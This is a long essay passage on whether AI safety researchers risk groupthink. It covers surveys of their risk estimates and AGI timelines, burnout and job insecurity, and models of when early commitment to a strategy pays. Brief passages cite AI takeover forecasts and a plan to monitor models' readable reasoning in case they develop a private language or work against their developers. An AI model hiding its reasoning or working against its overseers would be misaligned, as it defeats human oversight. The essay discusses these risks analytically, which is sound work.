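Researchers can also find groupthink because they are looking for it. Tetlock and his colleagues found that the attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran did not fit the pattern, but another study that Esser describes found all eight symptoms in it. Esser trusts Tetlock's result more because the method was more systematic. Two researchers studying a disputed building at Kent State University set stricter rules, requiring at least two examples of every cause or symptom, counting no example twice, and discarding evidence whose validity another source had questioned. They still concluded that groupthink had occurred. Their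 rules guard against stretching the evidence, but researchers could still pick a case because it went badly.

That last problem affects all three groups. People study them because something enormous happened, and quick agreements that turn out well attract fewer inquiries. Britain's early support for several vaccines is a partial exception, because the parliamentary committees examined it and praised it as prescient. If the vaccines had failed, the same confidence might have been cited as another example of groupthink.

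## What AI safety researchers believe and how much strain they report

AI safety researchers have answered questionnaires about what they expect from AI and how their work makes them feel. The argument holds only if they see a danger grave and close enough to count as a high external threat, and if that danger puts them under decision stress. Many do see such a danger, and many report strain, but it is unclear how much of the strain comes from having to choose a strategy.

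### Risk and timelines at the summit

The summit survey figures come from 59 people who answered in February 2026 and agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The figures leave out any attendees who refused. The organisers asked them to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and the year by which AGI had a 50 per cent chance of existing.

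| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |

Nine people put the risk at 70 per cent or more, which pulled the mean up to 34 per cent. The lowest answer was 5 per cent, which would be an intolerable risk in aviation. Thirteen respondents (22 per cent) gave AGI at least even odds of arriving by 2030, and 73 per cent gave it at least even odds by 2035.

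Under George's definition, a threat depends on what a person values, so these respondents face a grave one. It is harder to tell how close the threat seems to them, because the question about risk covered the 74 years to 2100 and the organisers did not ask when respondents expected a catastrophe. A 25 per cent risk spread evenly over that period would be about 0.4 per cent a year and less than 4 per cent over the next decade. Probably few respondents see the risk as evenly spread, since someone who expects AGI in 2033 is likely to put much of the danger in the few years afterwards.

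One participant in the online discussion of the results put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent. The same person mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would kill about half of all living people and have a 25 per cent chance of causing human extinction within 300 years. Together, these estimates imply about a 9 per cent chance of a takeover within ten years that eventually leads to extinction. So even someone who thinks the danger is close may think that humanity will probably survive it in some form.

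Respondents who expected AGI sooner had only a weak tendency to give a higher risk. The correlation between the two answers was −0.25, where −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, with risk falling as the expected date moved later. Timelines would then account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in risk (0.25² ≈ 0.06), and with 59 people a correlation this weak falls just short of statistical significance. Some respondents must expect AGI soon but think it fairly safe, while others expect it much later and think it deadly. The argument depends on people thinking the danger is both serious and close, but the published summary does not give the number of respondents who do.

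### Who came to the summit

The commenter who complained of an "echo chamber" guessed that the people the organisers invited represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter thought a better test of diversity was whether the organisers had invited the few people in each rival grouping who criticise the consensus most, and guessed that the summit would get a middling score. This commenter also objected to calling every attendee a leader, because the averages mix the views of a few influential thinkers with those of many other people.

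A third commenter pointed out that selection affects timelines as well as estimates of risk. People who think AGI is a century away have little reason to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe. Those who worry mainly about AI's current harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on "existential security".

These objections would be serious if the survey were used to estimate the real danger. They matter less here because the argument concerns what AI safety researchers believe, whether or not they are right, and those researchers are a group that selects itself for worry. The 59 respondents may still differ from the several thousand others in the field, most of whom have never attended such a summit. But if groupthink occurs among the people who run organisations and decide on grants, their beliefs are the most important ones to know.

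Selection also makes agreement hard to interpret. Half of the summit respondents gave a date for AGI between 2031 and 2036. In a 2023 survey of published AI researchers, half of the estimates for the full automation of work fell between about 2045 and some time after 2120, according to a commenter who compared the two surveys. The wording differed, and the earlier group answered more than two years before. Still, a filter on who enters the field would produce much the same narrow range as the summit's even if no one felt pressure to conform, so the range could be mistaken for a product of social pressure.

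The narrow range can also hide how unsure each person is. The same commenter cited Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10 per cent chance of arriving after 2195. Another commenter correctly replied that one person's uncertainty differs from the spread of many people's best guesses. But journalists may quote Kokotajlo as if he had a deadline, and a forecaster with a range of 168 years does not have one in the sense that the Scouts in Tel Aviv did.

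### AI researchers in general

The wider profession is much less worried. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 people who had recently posted AI papers online. When asked what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use came first, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation. Eighty-seven per cent thought AI's benefits were at least as great as its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater.

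The 3 per cent figure is the share of people who named existential risk as their greatest worry, while the summit's 25 per cent is a probability, so the two are not directly comparable. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity might still worry most about job losses. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately did not ask for probabilities. They criticise the 2023 survey for doing so, because they think it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

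They also collected their answers in June and July 2024, and fewer than one in ten of the people they contacted completed the survey. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and its researchers may have become more worried. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that AI safety researchers hold a minority view in their own profession. They therefore have plenty of colleagues elsewhere in AI who could challenge their assumptions, and Janis thought such challenges would protect a group. This depends on AI safety researchers talking to those colleagues and not dismissing them as complacent.

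### The autumn of 2026

The summit's respondents gave their answers before October 2026, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent assessment of how AI research and development was accelerating at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The assessment may have changed their views.

If AI research is speeding up, someone who forecast AGI in 2033 by assuming a steady pace would have reason to choose an earlier date. But many respondents may already have allowed for an acceleration. Faster AI research might also do little to speed up the development of robots, which one respondent expected to delay AGI as the summit's organisers defined it.

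In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback, gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he opened with what he called his most important sentence, that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that a person would have no more chance of stopping them than of stopping the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

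Christiano also put the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10 per cent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). His estimate for three years was close to 50 per cent. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that this figure assumes AI companies take no proactive steps to prevent a takeover. That condition is easily lost in repetition, and a researcher who hears only "50 per cent in three years" may conclude that nothing she does will make a difference, although Christiano was saying that the companies' behaviour could change the odds.

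A 10 per cent danger within a year is a high and immediate threat, yet Christiano has not rallied behind the prevailing plan. In an interview introduced in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argued that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from thieves. He thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He is pessimistic, but he has hope in Janis's sense because he thinks the companies could do much better.

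Christiano's opinion may influence other people's. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. A warning from him is more surprising than one from a lifelong pessimist, so it is reasonable for colleagues to take it seriously. But if many researchers shorten their timelines because he did, their agreement will add little evidence beyond his own judgement. Anyone who repeats the summit survey should ask respondents what changed their minds.

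### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Researchers can also feel hurried because they think everyone around them is. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that works on neglected approaches to alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and found that they had misjudged each other's timelines. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that they recruited almost all respondents through posts on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's debate takes place, and promised to give $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response. Men outnumbered women by about nine to one. Most respondents were under 30, but 18 per cent were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation.

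Respondents rated how much they agreed with statements such as one that alignment research was on track to solve alignment. They then rated how much they thought the research community as a whole agreed with each one. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought their colleagues generally did. The answers about superintelligent AI showed a similar pattern.

Psychologists call this kind of mistake pluralistic ignorance. Suppose a researcher thinks AGI is twelve years away and has an idea for a theory that would take six years to work out. She believes her colleagues expect AGI within five years, so she assumes a grant panel would reject the theory and her friends would think her complacent. She proposes nine months of tests on current models instead. Her colleagues see her choose quick work and infer that she expects AGI soon. If enough people reason like this, a field can plan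 its work around a deadline that few of its members believe in.

The pressure in this example can arise even if nobody is afraid of AI. It produces compliance rather than the sincere agreement that Janis had in mind. Compliance should be easier to correct, because people lose their reason to pretend once they learn that their colleagues privately agree with them.

There is little evidence that this has happened in AI safety. Berg and colleagues did not ask whether anyone had chosen a project because of what others seemed to believe. Their respondents also predicted very accurately which lines of research their colleagues considered promising, so they were not generally ignorant of each other's views. They may have misjudged their colleagues' timelines simply because people who expect AGI soon write about it more, and the mistake may not have affected what they chose to work on.

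Researchers' actual views had moved less by early 2026 than one might expect. Only 22 per cent of the summit's respondents gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2030, so most still did not expect it within about five years. The comparison is rough because the two surveys covered different people and defined AGI differently. The summit survey included no question about what respondents thought others would answer, so it is unknown whether the misreading has lasted.

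Most of the AE Studio respondents also doubted that the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived, which adds to the evidence that researchers see a serious threat. They also doubted that existing research covered the range of plausible approaches. This suggests they had not given up hope of a better plan, since people who had would be more likely to say that the field had tried everything worth trying.

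### Burnout, guilt and anxiety

Strain is harder to measure than belief because nobody has surveyed a representative sample of AI safety researchers about it. The figures that people in the field quote most often come from a survey by Spencer Greenberg, who runs the website Clearer Thinking, and his team. They surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes popular in effective altruism. Greenberg discussed the results on a podcast in the summer of 2026. Rodriguez (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, puts the sample at about 80 people. In the transcript, which 80,000 Hours published, Greenberg says it was 60 to 110 depending on the question, since some questions were optional and some people dropped out.

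Respondents chose from a list of psychological difficulties connected with their work, and the median respondent chose six. The most common was trouble switching off from work, at 68 per cent. Sixty per cent reported impostor syndrome, 59 per cent burnout, 56 per cent guilt and 54 per cent anxiety or worry. Fewer reported loneliness (32 per cent), hopelessness or depression (29 per cent), relationship difficulties (28 per cent) and fear of death (22 per cent). Forty-five per cent had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression.

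These percentages combine AI safety researchers with people who work on other causes, so they include, for example, the guilt that a campaigner against factory farming may feel about taking weekends off. People who are struggling may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about struggling, which would make the problem look more common than it is. But anyone who had already burned out and left would have been less likely to take part.

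The order of the difficulties is more informative than their exact frequencies. Respondents reported impostor syndrome nearly three times as often as fear of death, although the question about death included the deaths of loved ones and others. If Turner and colleagues are right that Janis meant threats to self-esteem, these people may be close to his condition, but more because they doubt themselves than because they fear extinction. Similarly, a survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety, or hoped to, found that more than four-fifths at least sometimes had feelings such as low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure in pursuing their careers.

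Greenberg's team combined hopelessness and depression in a single item because the two tend to go together. The 29 per cent who ticked it may have despaired about the world, their own work or nothing in particular. The figure also doesn't show whether they could imagine a better strategy than the leading one.

Some respondents said that their anxiety fell once they started doing something about the problem, however small, and a couple complained that they could not say on the form that the work had improved their mental health. If they are typical, AI safety researchers may be calmer than people outside the field who are equally worried about AI but have no way to act on it. This would weaken the second step of the argument, which relies on the assumption that the people who believe in the danger and try to prevent it feel the most strain.

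### Insecure jobs or existential stakes

When another writer publicised Greenberg's figures as a sign of a mental health problem in AI safety, a commenter asked whether the figures were unusual. The commenter used a GPT model to find figures for early-career academics, mostly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who, like AI safety researchers, tend to be young and ambitious and to work long hours.

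| Difficulty | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Impostor syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent impostor thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% had symptoms of an anxiety disorder (17% in another study) |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 27% had symptoms of a depressive disorder (24% in another study) |
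| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely during the Covid-19 pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% had considered leaving because of their mental health |

The academic figures come from several studies that asked different questions, so small differences between the columns are not meaningful. Several of the academic measures are also stricter. Far more people would tick "loneliness" on a list than would qualify as severely lonely, and most anxious people do not have the symptoms of an anxiety disorder. The academics may therefore be worse off than the people in Greenberg's survey, even where the percentages are similar.

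The commenter concluded that AI safety might have recreated the conditions of an ordinary high-pressure workplace, with long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers. They added that people in the field have a motive to overlook this, because it is more flattering to attribute their stress to the stakes of their work than to a short contract.

Someone else replied that academics have good reasons to be miserable, including low pay, too many PhDs for the available posts and no job security. AI safety is comparatively well funded and, in this person's view, lacks those problems. If its workers are just as miserable, something else must be the cause, and the obvious candidate is constantly thinking about catastrophe.

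The reply depends on whether jobs in AI safety are secure, and the first commenter responded with evidence that many are not. People who run the field's training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many of them lasting only a few months. AI safety organisations had an estimated 1,100 full-time posts in 2025, although this figure counts jobs at one time and the fellowship figure counts places over a year. Of 647 people who had completed at least one of nine fellowships, about a fifth had done more than one. A leading programme tracked one group of 18 people after their funded extension and found that five months later, three were unemployed and only about three had jobs at established organisations.

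The commenter conceded that some fellowships pay better than academia, and did not claim that existential risk contributes nothing. But these numbers remove the main reason to think existential risk must be the cause. They also fit the survey from Australia and New Zealand, in which the strongest barrier to an AI safety career was a lack of well-paid local jobs, closely followed by a lack of mentors.

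A third explanation is that anxious people are more likely to enter the field. The AE Studio respondents scored significantly higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions such as worry and sadness. This was their largest personality difference, ahead of openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may be part of what draws people to AI safety. If so, some of them would have been anxious in other jobs too. People's scores on such tests are fairly stable over their lives, which is evidence against the job having made them neurotic, but one survey cannot rule that out.

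All three explanations could be partly true, and they could reinforce each other. A senior programme manager in the field suggested that the moral stakes make it hard to stop thinking about work, so people burn out even without working especially long hours. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where many organisations are based, someone can discuss AI with colleagues at lunch, housemates at dinner and friends at a party afterwards. A person who worries easily and whose fellowship ends in six weeks will probably find this harder to bear than a calm person with a permanent job.

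The strain's likely effect on people's choice of strategy depends on its cause. A fellow who needs a new grant by March has a reason to propose whatever she thinks the grant-makers already like. That could make the field more uniform, but it would resemble the caution of the Manhattan Project scientists who feared for their careers. Someone who finds agreement comforting because she is afraid of extinction would be closer to Janis's account. A two-year contract could help the first person but would do little for the second. To find out which is more common, researchers would need to compare people who hold the same beliefs about AI but have different kinds of job, and nobody in the dispute had such data.

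### Strain and judgement

Of Greenberg's respondents, 52 per cent said that their difficulties at least moderately harmed their effectiveness or productivity. Greenberg describes productivity as roughly time multiplied by efficiency multiplied by importance, but did not ask respondents which of the three had suffered. A burned-out researcher may work fewer hours, and a tired one may take all day to fix a bug. Only importance depends on choosing the right thing to work on, so the result does not show that strain leads to bad decisions.

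Greenberg argues that constant alertness harms people's judgement as well as their health. He calls this state hypervigilance, and gives the example of someone who cannot stop checking the news about AI. Janis and Mann used the word differently, to mean frantic indecision as a deadline approaches. A researcher could check the news compulsively for years without facing such a decision. Greenberg's argument may well be right, but he bases it on general psychology and comparisons with athletes, and his survey did not test anyone's judgement.

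Calmer researchers would not necessarily make better decisions. Janis and Mann thought that people need to be worried before they will make the effort to search for options, and in Tait's study the more stressed executives re-examined their options more. A researcher who lies awake doubting her team's plan might be the most likely to find its flaw. One of Greenberg's respondents described swinging between frantic work and burnout with procrastination. If that procrastination extended to strategy, it would delay agreement.

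The decisions that do cause distress seem to be mostly personal. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, had also spoken to therapists whose clients work on existential risk. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, these clients agonise over whether to have children, where to live and how much to save for a retirement they may never have. Such choices can cause decision stress, but people can make them without deciding whether governments should pause AI development.

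The therapists' clients do fight about one strategic choice, whether to work on safety at a company building the most advanced AI. Some people think such jobs reduce the danger, and others think they add to it. Rodriguez said that when the stakes feel existential, people who disagree about this can end up accusing a friend of helping to end the world, and that some can no longer relate to their closest friends because of it.

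A researcher who has seen a friendship end this way may keep her next doubt to herself, which would make her circle look more united than it is. Or she may say what she thinks and find new friends who share her view, which would make each circle more uniform and the field more divided. The therapists' accounts concern people who sought help, so they cannot show which response is more common among researchers in general.

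Strain could also change what the field believes by changing who stays in it. If the 45 per cent who have considered leaving or cutting back include many who doubt the prevailing strategy, their departure would leave a group that agrees more, even though nobody had changed their mind. If they are mainly the most anxious, their departure would make the field calmer and perhaps less inclined to question itself. One easy way for an organisation to learn more about this would be to ask everyone who resigns what they thought of its strategy and keep a record of the answers.

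## When early commitment to a strategy is reasonable

A safety team that adopts its director's plan after one meeting may have decided too soon, or it may have avoided wasting a year. Its agreement is premature closure only if looking at alternatives would have been worth the time, which depends on how long the search would have taken and what it would probably have found.

### The price of a search

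Suppose the team's plan adds *a* percentage points to the chance of avoiding a catastrophe each year the team works on it, and a better plan would add *b*. The team can stop work for *e* years to look for the better plan, and has a probability *q* of finding it. If the search fails, the team goes back to the old plan. AGI arrives in *T* years, after which the team's work makes no difference.

If the team never searches, it adds *aT* points. If it searches, it has *T* − *e* years of work left, and adds *b* points in each of them if it found the better plan and *a* points if it did not. Searching does better on average when

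*q*(*b* − *a*)(*T* − *e*) > *ae*.

The left side is the expected gain from the better plan, and the right side is the work the team gives up while it searches.

The table uses a plan worth 2 points a year, a better plan worth 5, and a one-year search with a 25 per cent chance of success. The last column shows the chance of success needed for the search to break even.

| Years until AGI | Points without a search | Points with a search | Chance of success needed |
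|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 24.75 | 7% |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | 17% |
| 3 | 6 | 5.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.75 | 67% |
| Even odds of 3 or 10 | 13 | 15.1 | 12% |

With ten years left, a team that commits to a strategy without searching first loses almost five points, so its agreement is premature. With three years left, the same team does better by committing, though only by half a point. Committing becomes the better choice when less than about three years and eight months remain. This can be true even if nobody on the team is frightened or impatient for any answer.

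Like a short timeline, low hope of finding a better plan makes further searching less worthwhile, because it means a low value for *q* or for the difference between *b* and *a*. So two of the beliefs that might lead AI safety researchers into groupthink are also good reasons to stop searching. If a team with both beliefs agrees quickly, an outsider can't tell from that alone whether it reasoned well.

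Stress would matter if it distorted the team's estimates. Suppose the true chance of finding a better plan is 25 per cent, but the team is so anxious for its own plan to be good that it puts the chance at 5 per cent and decides not to search. That is a mistake if it has ten years left, but with three years left, not searching would be right even at 25 per cent, so the distortion does no harm. In this model, underrating the alternatives does the most harm to people who have plenty of time.

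Uncertainty about the date favours searching. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in three years or in ten, the team risks losing half a point by searching, for a chance of gaining 4.75. Committing is the better choice only if the team is more than 90 per cent sure of the three-year date. A researcher who plans for a single likely year will therefore commit too often.

A short timeline also justifies skipping a long search much more than it justifies skipping a short one. With three years left, a week's search is worthwhile even if its chance of success is only 0.5 per cent. For Cora, who expects AGI next year, a month's search would be worthwhile if she thought she had even a 7 per cent chance of finding a better strategy in that month. She would find less in a month than in a year, but a month may be enough to ask the people who disagree with her what they would do.

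### Many people and unfinished work

The model's most important omission is that AI safety has several thousand people, so some can search while the rest keep working. Suppose AGI is three years away and a tenth of the field spends a year searching, with half the whole team's chance of success. The field gives up 0.2 points of work and can expect to gain 0.75. Searching is now worthwhile, although it wasn't on the same timeline for a team that had to stop all other work.

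Diminishing returns are another reason why a field would usually do best to have some people working on a plan and others searching for alternatives. If a thousand people are already working on one plan, the last hundred probably contribute less than a tenth of the progress, so the field loses little by moving them to the search. The search has diminishing returns too, and a second hundred searchers will probably repeat much of what the first hundred did.

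This calculation assumes that everyone will switch if the searchers find something better. If the other nine-tenths have frozen on the old plan, most of the benefit disappears. It also assumes that people count the benefit to others. A researcher who considers only the benefit to her own work may sensibly decide not to look for a new plan, and if all her colleagues do the same, nobody will search.

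Some better plans take a long time to think of. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on how the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear bomber fleets. Each side needed proof that the other had really destroyed its aircraft, and somebody eventually suggested sawing them in half where the other side's spy planes could see. Ord thinks people find such ideas only after thinking about a problem for quite a long time. If he is right, the chance of success may be close to zero for the first year of a search and rise later, in which case a short timeline rules out more than the model implies. But people remember this search because it worked, and they probably forget many that didn't.

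Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that unfinished research may still be useful because researchers could hand it to AI systems capable of continuing it. Without that work, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which directions to explore. A theorist who expects to need ten years could therefore have a reason to begin even if AGI is three years away. The argument is weaker if the AI could quickly reproduce her three years of work, and it holds only if the AI can be trusted to do the rest. She would also have less time for other work, such as testing the models that companies are about to release.

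### Two kinds of emergency

The model also assumes the team knows how much its plan is worth. Anna Salamon, who had been involved in AI safety since the late 2000s, thought nobody had a very good idea of what would make AI safe. People had told her they were putting parts of their lives on hold because AI was an emergency. Salamon (2022) argued in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* that how much to sacrifice depends on the time scale and on how well people know what would help.

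She argues that time matters because people can often get more done now by using up something they will need later. Someone with five hours to solve a problem may be right to skip a night's sleep, but someone with a year will achieve more by sleeping normally. Knowledge also matters, she argues, because sacrifice makes sense when people can see what they will gain from it. A person who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage may be right to work long hours in a job that leaves them too tired to think. Someone who does not know what would solve their problem should be much slower to give up their general abilities, which are more likely to be useful than whatever they would get in exchange.

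Salamon thought that even over five years, most of the people burning themselves out on one approach might contribute at least as much by building their skills and understanding. She based this more on the lack of a good map than on timelines, and would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period for AI came within a couple of years or after more than thirty. She still favoured the obvious alignment experiments where people could do them without exhausting themselves.

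A poor understanding of which plans work can greatly change the model's result. If three years are left and the team's plan adds only 0.2 points a year instead of 2, a year-long search needs just a 2 per cent chance of success to break even. However, people who cannot tell which plans work may also fail to recognise a better one when they find it, which lowers the search's chance of success. Salamon's argument is therefore a stronger reason not to give up everything for the current plan than to expect much from a search.

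Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested in the comments that a high rate of burnout might be worth accepting, though he stressed he was very unsure. He thought some people were good enough for a job in the field if they worked obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they worked 35. Such a person might do best to try the longer hours, even at the risk of burning out and leaving for good. This would be especially true if many more people were going to join the field later, because work done now would then matter more.

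Salamon replied that she would agree if everything depended on one engineering project and each person's contribution mattered for only a year or two. She did not think either was true. New researchers could expect to be more productive in two years, and the field needed people alert enough to notice when a project had stopped making sense. She also drew on her own experience. In 2009 she had told herself that she could cut corners because she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, after which she would be a negligible part of the effort, but thirteen years later she still thought her contribution mattered.

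Probably the best objection came from a commenter called steven0461, who argued that if Salamon wanted people to keep up their hobbies for the sake of AI safety, she should explain how an hour spent on Egyptology or repairing motorcycles would do more good than another hour on AI risk. Her reply to Shlegeris partly answers this, but it supports rest and curiosity in general more than any particular hobby. Ben Pace added that many free-time activities make people happy or popular without making them more capable.

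There was little evidence on either side. Salamon wrote that a number of people had lost the ability to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests after getting involved in effective altruism or AI safety. When another commenter asked how many, she said she clearly recalled five who had told her so unprompted, and guessed that it applied to about twenty more. These numbers show that it happens, but not how often, or whether those people did worse work as a result.

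Rob Bensinger liked the essay but worried that such advice can set ordinary life against work on AI, as if the two were unrelated. A parent who wants their children to grow up has an ordinary reason to care about extinction. He also thought many people need to hear nearly the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves and could do harder work without breaking down. If he is right, a single rule about effort will be wrong for much of the field.

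Another commenter, TekhneMakre, drew a different lesson from the lack of a map. People who are short of time and do not know what to do may need to get better at philosophy, because it can reveal options they had not seen. TekhneMakre compared their situation to a software project whose programmers have misunderstood the problem, so that writing more code hardly helps. This is an argument for searching for options even in an emergency, and it applies best to Salamon's second kind of emergency, in which nobody yet knows what would work.

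### Planning as if time were short

Many researchers think they should plan for an early AGI even if a later one is more likely. In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, asked in *What's the short timeline plan?* what an AI company should do if it expected to build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of no more than three months. He put the chance of an AI able to replace a top researcher by then at more than 10 per cent, which he thought high enough that companies should publish detailed plans for it. He found the existing lists of ideas inadequate and described his own as the minimum that companies should do.

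In his plan, Hobbhahn assumed that researchers would make no great breakthrough in alignment and that governments would sign no major treaty. The plan then required companies, at a minimum, to prevent the theft of their models and to ensure that the first AI to speed up alignment research substantially was not successfully working against them. His assumptions suit a plan for the worst case, but they exclude some alternatives. Someone who adopted the plan without remembering why he had made those assumptions might conclude that treaties were not worth studying.

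Others have since worked on what he left out. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, for an agreement between the United States and China that would hold even if each expected the other to cheat. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing chips, and move them to data centres that both countries could inspect. Many people will think this is politically impossible, as British modellers thought a lockdown was in early March 2020.

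Researchers can plan for an early AGI without devoting most of their effort to it. The usual argument for devoting most of it is that a given amount of work would make more difference if AGI comes soon, because few people will have had time to prepare. In that case, researchers also know roughly which companies will build it and how, whereas work aimed at 2040 may rest on wrong guesses about both.

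The newsletter Multiplier illustrates the argument with someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy. The degree would take up 2027 and 2028 and make them 40 per cent more effective in each year from then until 2036, but no more effective after that. The example uses AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimates of when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effect on the future. In these estimates, about 15 per cent of the importance falls before 2029, 45 per cent between 2029 and 2036, and 40 per cent later.

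If work counts equally whenever it is done, taking the degree scores slightly higher up to 2036, at 63 (45 × 1.4) compared with 60 (15 + 45) for going straight into a job. Multiplier counts work before 2029 three times as heavily as work between 2029 and 2036, and work after 2036 a third as heavily. With these weights, the job scores 90 (3 × 15 + 45) and the degree still scores 63.

The threefold figure came from answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey and, according to the post, could be completely wrong. But the job is still the better choice as long as work before 2029 counts more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years, so the result depends much more on whether early work has any extra leverage than on the exact amount.

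William MacAskill and Mia Taylor questioned this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). With more time, people concerned about AI can raise more money, train more researchers and understand the problem better. Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if what follows is likely to go well. MacAskill and Taylor guessed that a future without a takeover would be about 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if AI fully automated its own research and development by 2035 than if it did so by 2027. Their main reason was that a very fast transition would make it easier for a few people to seize power.

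On MacAskill's figures, and leaving aside how likely each date is, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should prioritize the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.5 points. Forethought judged that experienced researchers who could start immediately might well meet that threshold, but that funders probably would not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in two years. For people trying to improve the future that follows if there is no takeover, the note tentatively recommended planning for dates as late as 2045.

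These estimates are very rough. MacAskill and Taylor wrote that on a different day they might have estimated that the future looked best with the shortest timeline. Their distinction between kinds of work is more reliable than their numbers. A researcher and a funder who agree about when AGI will arrive can reasonably plan for different dates. So if everyone in the field planned for 2027, the field would probably be making a mistake, even if most individuals had good reasons.

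Pessimists may have less reason than optimists to concentrate on an early AGI. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely will probably expect most of the danger to come from an unusually early AGI, so they should focus on preventing a catastrophe in that case. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is almost certain may see a realistic chance of success only if AGI comes late, and should prepare for that. A pessimist who rushes into short-term work because everything looks hopeless may therefore be doing the opposite of what makes sense given their own beliefs.

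Delaney also argues that people who plan for early AGI can switch to slower projects if it does not arrive, while those who plan for late AGI may have no time to switch if it comes early. This argument holds only for people who do switch. Some work, such as building a movement, also takes many years and cannot be rushed at the end. After weighing these and other reasons, Delaney suggests planning for the date by which AGI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving.

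Giving much more weight to short timelines does not always justify skipping a search. For the earlier team with even odds of three or ten years, searching is still better if each point gained in the three-year case is worth three times as much as one gained in the ten-year case. The team should commit immediately only if a point in the three-year case is worth more than nine times as much. If the team were certain it had three years, it should commit immediately whatever the weighting, because it would expect a search to lose more points than it gained.

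### Signs of reasoned commitment

Someone who has committed for good reasons should be able to estimate roughly how long they have, how well their plan will work, and how likely they are to find a better one. These estimates will be guesses, but other people can check whether they support the decision. If a director says AGI is ten years away and a year's search would have a one in four chance of more than doubling the team's progress, his refusal to search needs another explanation.

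A team that commits early should also be able to name the alternatives it rejected and explain what was wrong with each in terms its supporters would accept. Being able to do this suggests that the team compared its options, though it may still have chosen badly. If members can describe the rival plans only as foolish or cowardly, they probably haven't considered them seriously, and are close to the crude stereotyping that Janis lists as a symptom of groupthink.

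The most useful sign that an early commitment is reasonable is that the researcher has said what would change it. Hobbhahn preferred to keep AI models reasoning in language people can read and to monitor that reasoning. He wrote that evidence of models developing a private language through training would change his view significantly. He would then want the companies to disclose the evidence quickly and put much more effort into decoding the language. His plan already included a second line of defence that does not rely on readable reasoning. In her reply to Shlegeris, Salamon similarly described the circumstances in which she would accept his argument.

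Relief can be another sign of strain. Pace wrote in a later review of Salamon's essay that he was drawn to emergencies because they seem to leave no choice. A person putting out a fire does not have to weigh difficult trade-offs or take responsibility for them. A researcher who seems relieved that AGI is coming too soon for any discussion of strategy might ask herself whether she believes it partly because of the relief. Her timeline could still be right, and she would have to examine the evidence about AI to find out.

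Salamon offered a more practical test for people who say the danger of AI has changed their lives. Some become braver, look after themselves and take up research that might surprise them. Others rely on stimulants, have no time for exercise or textbooks, and can't take an interest in anything new. She thought the first group had recognized what mattered, while the second was using up resources it would need later. The test is better at showing how people are living than whether their strategy is right, but someone who can't take an interest in anything new is unlikely to notice a better plan.

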